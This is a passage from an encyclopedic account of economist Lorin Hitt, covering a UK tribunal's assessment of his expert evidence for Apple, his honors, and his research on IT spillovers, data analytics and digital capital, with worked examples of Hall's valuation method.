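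The tribunal also described two of Apple's other experts, on security and accounting, as advocates, and called a security expert on Kent's side combative and unhelpful. It noticed some advocacy in Kent's main economist, Hal Singer, but found his evidence very helpful overall. Its criticism of Hitt is still among the most detailed in its review of the witnesses, and covers his conduct as an expert as well as the strength of his arguments.

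The tribunal ruled that Apple had abused a dominant position by shutting out competition and charging excessive prices. *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions* (Reuters, 2025) reported that the tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal in November 2025. Apple could still ask a higher court. *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling* (Zekaria, 2026) reported in March that the Court of Appeal would hear Apple's request for permission together with the appeal itself.

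### Honors

Hitt received a Career grant from the National Science Foundation in 1998. Most of his later honors come from the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS), a professional association whose Information Systems Society represents his field. In 2021 the society made him a Distinguished Fellow for his intellectual contributions to the discipline, ten years after Brynjolfsson received the same title. INFORMS's *ISS Award Winners* also lists Elena Karahanna, Sudha Ram, Olivia Sheng and Veda Storey as fellows for 2021. That year Hitt also received the society's Practical Impacts Award, with Alok Gupta and Geoffrey Parker, for leadership and lasting influence on industry.

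*Measuring information technology spillovers*, which Hitt wrote with Prasanna Tambe, was a runner-up for a best-paper award in 2019, according to INFORMS. In 2025 he shared the society's Bapna-Ghose Social Justice Best Paper Award with Xiaoning Wang and Lynn Wu for a study of social media and unequal access to venture capital, one of three winning papers that year.

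## How did his research move on to IT workers, data analytics and AI?

In his later research, Hitt counted IT workers as well as computers. The hardware surveys he had used in his work with Brynjolfsson became less consistent after the mid-1990s. Firms also began renting computing power over the internet, so the machines they owned became a less accurate measure of how much IT they used.

He did most of this work with three colleagues who are now at Wharton. Prasanna Tambe studies technical workers and their skills. He was at New York University when he and Hitt published their first papers on the subject. Lynn Wu studies how firms use data analytics and AI to innovate. Daniel Rock studies what technical talent and investments in AI are worth to firms.

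### IT workers and spillovers

Tambe and Hitt obtained employment records from a leading online jobs board, where about ten million people had posted or updated their career histories in 2007. Each history lists employers, job titles and dates, so a résumé from 2007 also shows where a programmer worked in 1995. By adding up these histories, they could estimate a firm's IT staff for each of the previous twenty years. The records cover as much as one-sixth of the American IT workforce, according to Brookings' *Job Hopping*, a commentary on the research.

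People who use a jobs board change employers more often than most. Those in the sample had been in their jobs for an average of 4 years, compared with 6.3 years for IT workers in a national survey, although the two groups had similar levels of education.

The staff records also bear on Hitt's earlier finding that computers pay off slowly. Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (2011), in *The Price and Quantity of IT-Related Intangible Capital*, compared each firm with itself over time and found almost no effect of hardware on output. When they measured IT by staff instead, the output elasticity was 0.082 and clearly different from zero. Errors in the hardware data may have hidden some of the short-term benefit, or staff numbers may follow training and reorganization more closely than equipment does.

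Tambe and Hitt used the same records to look for IT spillovers, the gains that one firm gets from another firm's IT investment. A programmer who has installed a new ordering system at one company can help the next employer avoid the mistakes made there, even though the first company paid for the experience. *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments* (Tambe and Hitt, 2010) added an input to the usual production function, the IT of the companies from which a firm had hired its IT workers. Suppose a firm hires three people from a company with $100 million of IT and one from a company with $20 million. Weighting each company by its share of the hires gives an outside pool of $80 million. If firms with larger pools produce more from the same staff and equipment, they may be gaining from what their new workers learned elsewhere.

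In the published version, *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth*, Tambe and Hitt estimated that over two decades these spillovers had contributed 20 to 30 percent as much to productivity growth as firms' own IT investments. Job moves also explained most of the benefit of being near other firms that use a lot of IT.

Tambe and Hitt repeated the test with workers in other occupations, because firms that hire from one another may simply be alike or share in the same local boom. They found no such benefit, which makes general similarity a less likely explanation. The test does less to rule out the possibility that a firm with good technical managers both attracts experienced IT staff and uses its computers better. In *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* (2018), Hitt, Wu and Fujie Jin found that firms gained more when their IT hires came from a diverse network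 of companies, but that this diversity made little difference for other workers.

Tambe and Hitt also returned to the link between computers and workplace organization in a study of about 304 nursing homes in New York State. They compared changes at homes that adopted electronic medical records with changes at homes that did not. Adoption raised productivity by about 1 percent and costs by about 2.7 percent, according to the Wharton School page's summary of the 2016 paper. Homes that gave staff more say in decisions and encouraged them to solve problems together avoided the extra cost, and their productivity rose by 1.5 percent or more. Tambe and Hitt found no effect on the quality of care.

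### Data analytics and invention

Résumés list skills as well as jobs, so Hitt and his colleagues could also identify firms whose employees knew how to analyze data. With Wu and Bowen Lou, then a doctoral student at Wharton, he matched these skills to patents to see whether data analytics helps firms invent.

In *Data Analytics, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, Wu, Hitt and Lou (2020) surveyed 331 firms about their practices and used the patents of more than 2,000 listed firms to distinguish entirely new technologies from new combinations of existing ones. Analytics was more common and more valuable in firms that improved their processes or combined a diverse set of existing technologies. It appeared less useful for creating entirely new technologies. Wu, Hitt and Lou reasoned that analysts can search a large body of existing knowledge for useful combinations, but have little data on something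 that nobody has made before.

The benefit also depended on how firms organized their inventors. In *Data Analytics Supports Decentralized Innovation* (2019), Wu, Lou and Hitt studied 1,864 listed firms from 1988 to 2013, using patents to work out which inventors collaborated. Firms with separate groups of inventors wanted more analytics skills and gained more productivity from them than firms with one central group. Most of the gain came from the skills of employees who were not inventors, which suggests that analysts helped the separate groups find and use one another's knowledge. The researchers thought this could help explain why innovation seemed to have slowed even as firms spent more on analytics, much as poor organization had helped explain the productivity paradox.

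Their next study dealt with firms that had recently made an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public. Innovation tends to decline after an IPO, although the firm has just raised money. Managers face pressure to meet quarterly targets, must disclose more to competitors, and own a smaller share of any success. *Innovation Strategy After IPO* (Wu, Lou and Hitt, 2025; first published online in 2024) found that the quality of innovation declined less at firms that, after listing, acquired skills in data analysis and machine learning, which the paper calls "AI analytics". The sample had 1,471 firms, of which 1,080 went public and the rest stayed private, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Analytics Spurs Innovation at Newly Public Firms*.

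Again, the firms mainly produced new combinations of existing technologies. Analytics eased the effects of short-term targets and disclosure but did little about managers' weaker incentives. The firms chose whether to hire people with these skills, so those that did may already have been more committed to research. The main data end in 2013, with an extension to 2019, so the study does not cover the generative AI systems that followed. An earlier abstract, still on Hitt's Wharton School page, describes the same skills as "data analytics" without mentioning AI.

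### Measuring digital capital

Hitt and Brynjolfsson had used hidden assets to explain the high returns on computers, and they later tried to measure those assets with Tambe and Rock. *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2020) defines digital capital as the intangible capital that firms build up around their IT and that does not appear on their balance sheets. It includes redesigned processes and employees' knowledge of the firm's own systems, but not general education, which workers take with them when they leave.

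Researchers can use stock-market values to detect such assets. Suppose investors value a company at $1,000 million, while its buildings, equipment, cash and other recorded assets are worth $700 million. The investors presumably expect income from something else worth $300 million. In a single company, this could be a brand, a patent or a well-trained workforce. With data on many companies, a regression can estimate how much of the unexplained value is associated with IT.

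In 2002, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computers a firm owned was associated with about $11 of market value. If accounts recorded every asset, the figure should be about a dollar, plus something for the cost of installing the computers. They attributed the difference to assets that make computers useful but don't appear in the accounts, which firms with more computers also had more of.

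The 2020 paper extends this work with employment histories from LinkedIn. In data for 1987 to 2016, each dollar spent on IT staff was associated with about $14 of market value. The figure fell to about $9 when Tambe and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, so about a third of the first estimate came from lasting differences between firms. Since shareholders do not own the staff, most of this value should belong to the assets that the staff helped to build. Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2021) disclosed in the Brookings version of *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* that LinkedIn could review the paper for confidential information before publication but had no other editorial control.

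They estimated a firm's digital capital in a given year by multiplying the size of its IT staff by the market value associated with each IT worker across all firms around that time. Two firms with the same number of IT workers in the same year therefore get the same estimate, even if only one has trained its staff well.

### Separating price from quantity

The value of digital capital can rise because firms have more of it or because investors put a higher price on what is already there. Only a larger quantity lets firms produce more. The economist Robert Hall published a method in 2001 for separating the two, using a pair of equations:

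V = q × K

q = 1 + α × (K − K₀) / K₀

V is the value of the capital, K is this year's quantity and K₀ is last year's. The price, q, is what a unit is worth once it is in use, compared with what it costs to buy. The second equation reflects the cost of expanding quickly. Reorganizing in a hurry causes more costly disruption, so a firm will do it only if the finished asset is worth much more than its purchase cost. The number α sets how steeply that extra cost rises.

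Suppose last year's stock was 200, the market value that recorded assets cannot explain is now 400, and α is 2. If the firm had added nothing, the price would be 1 and the stock would be worth only 200. If it had doubled its stock to 400, the price would be 3 and the stock would be worth 1,200. The answer must lie in between:

400 = K × [1 + 2 × (K − 200) / 200]

This gives a stock of about 256 and a price of about 1.56. The stock has grown by 28 percent, and the rest of the increase in value comes from a higher price. The next year's calculation starts from 256, so the method needs data with no gaps, which the LinkedIn histories supplied.

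Tambe and colleagues set α at 3 in their main series. In the example, that would give a stock of about 243 and a price of about 1.65. They found that halving or doubling α changed the level of the estimated quantities but left their path over time much the same. They assumed that firms started with no digital capital, and other starting amounts made little difference to the later pattern.

### What the estimates show

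The main results come from 277 large firms that were in the data every year from 1987 to 2016. Their digital capital averaged about $5 billion per firm at the height of the dot-com boom around 2000, then lost about half its value. Much of that rise and fall came from changes in its price. Its value rose again after 2010, but the price stayed close to 1, so the method attributes this increase to a larger quantity.

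The 2020 abstract puts digital capital at "at least 25%" of firms' assets by the end of the period. The body of the paper gives a smaller figure, 20 to 25 percent of physical capital. If a firm has $100 million of physical capital and $25 million of digital capital, digital capital is 20 percent of the two combined, and a smaller share once cash and other assets are included. The estimates have also changed between versions.

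| Version | Size of digital capital | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 forerunner, with data to about 2005 | A third of physical capital in the text, a quarter in the abstract | Loses 6 to 8 percent a year, about half the rate for research and development |
| 2019 | About 25 percent of total assets | Loses value at close to the rate for research and development, and faster as AI spreads |
| 2020 | At least 25 percent of assets in the abstract, 20 to 25 percent of physical capital in the text | Predicts productivity about three years later |
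| Current version, under review | At least 25 percent of assets | Predicts later productivity, with no delay given in the abstract |

The current version uses the name IT-related intangible capital (ITIC), as the 2011 paper did.

Most of the growth was in "superstar" firms, defined in the paper as the top tenth by market value. The less valuable half of the sample accumulated almost no digital capital. Brynjolfsson said in a 2021 talk that the top tenth had about 2.5 times as much digital capital as the next tenth, according to Luohan Academy's *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (2021). Google, Facebook and Amazon are not among the 277 firms because they are too young, and the gap was wider in a larger sample that included newer firms. But the rise in concentration came mostly from one broad sector covering information, finance, real estate and professional services. Digital capital per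 employee stopped becoming more concentrated after about 2008, so the later increase in concentration mostly reflects the growth of the largest firms.

The link with productivity is less certain. With lasting differences between firms removed, the output elasticity of digital capital was 0.023, and it was highest, at 0.024, for productivity about two years later (the abstract gives three years). The estimate grew from 0.005 over one year to 0.026 over ten, as expected if new ways of working take time to raise productivity. From 1997 to 2000 it was 0.093, more than double that of IT capital, but after finer adjustments for industry it was not clearly different from zero. These tests stop around 2000 because the hardware data they need became unreliable, so they cannot show whether the digital capital that firms built up after 2010 made them more productive.

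### Market power and optimism

Share prices reflect more than productive assets. At Brynjolfsson's talk, Neil Thompson of MIT asked why share prices should measure digital capital at all, when they might only reflect supply and demand for shares. Shang-Jin Wei of Columbia raised the effects of globalization and changing market structure.

Hall's method assumes competitive markets, which is hardest to accept for the most valuable firms. Suppose half of the unexplained 400 in the example comes from the firm's monopoly pricing. The true value of its digital capital is then 200, and the same equations give a stock of 200 and a price of 1. The stock has therefore not grown, although the original calculation showed growth of 28 percent.

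Tambe and colleagues deal better with the objection that market values reflect investors' optimism than with the objection that they reflect market power. They use only the part of market value associated with IT, and their method counted much of the dot-com boom as a temporary rise in the price of digital capital. They accept that the method's assumptions may fail from year to year but consider them reasonable over longer periods. However, a monopoly can last for decades, and if firms with market power also employ many IT workers, the method will count some of their monopoly profit as digital capital.

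The productivity results are some evidence that the estimates reflect more than investor optimism, which does not by itself raise output. They are weaker evidence against market power as an explanation, because a firm that charges more for the same goods can look more productive when researchers measure output in dollars. The finding that large firms with many IT workers have high market values is therefore better supported than the claim that digital capital accounts for a quarter of their assets.

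### What this says about AI

Hitt's published views on AI come from co-authored papers, and he has no known public statements on AI safety, risk or regulation. He and his co-authors made their strongest claims about AI in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the digital capital paper. They reported that firms investing in AI had high market values before they had higher revenue or productivity, and took this to mean that investors expected large returns later. The 2020 and current abstracts omit both this result and the finding that digital capital was losing value faster as AI spread.

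Rock presented related results at a conference of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in July 2021. He reported in his slides, *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (Rock, 2021), that firms with more digital capital later had more employees with AI skills. The relationship was modest. Firms with 10 percent more digital capital had about 0.6 percent more AI skills a year later and 0.9 percent more after four years. Rock concluded that AI was already associated with market value but that firms had yet to build the intangible capital that would bring in revenue. Under Hall's equations, a new technology should show this pattern because a small stock that grows quickly has a high price, though a high price could equally mean that investors expect too much.

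In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Chad Syverson developed the argument about delay without Hitt. They argued that firms adopting AI must also invest in new processes and skills, an investment that national accounts measure poorly. Measured productivity falls at first, because employees spend time on work that produces nothing to sell, and rises later when the investment pays off. Brynjolfsson predicted in his 2021 talk that productivity growth in developed countries would soon pick up.

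Wu has been more willing than Hitt to apply their joint findings to newer systems. She told Knowledge at Wharton in 2024 that she expected the pattern in the IPO study to continue with generative AI, because large language models are "really about turbocharging combinations". She has also continued the work on complements without Hitt. In *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, Wu and Wang (2025) used data on 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020 to study how a firm's way of developing products affects what it gains from AI.

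That study is about organization and AI, and does not test the stock-market measure of digital capital. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) is about the productivity J-curve in industrial uses of AI, so it is closer to the question of delay. *Deep Capital for Deep Learning*, a working paper by Tambe, Rock and Berry Wang listed on Tambe's *Papers* page, may be a more direct successor.
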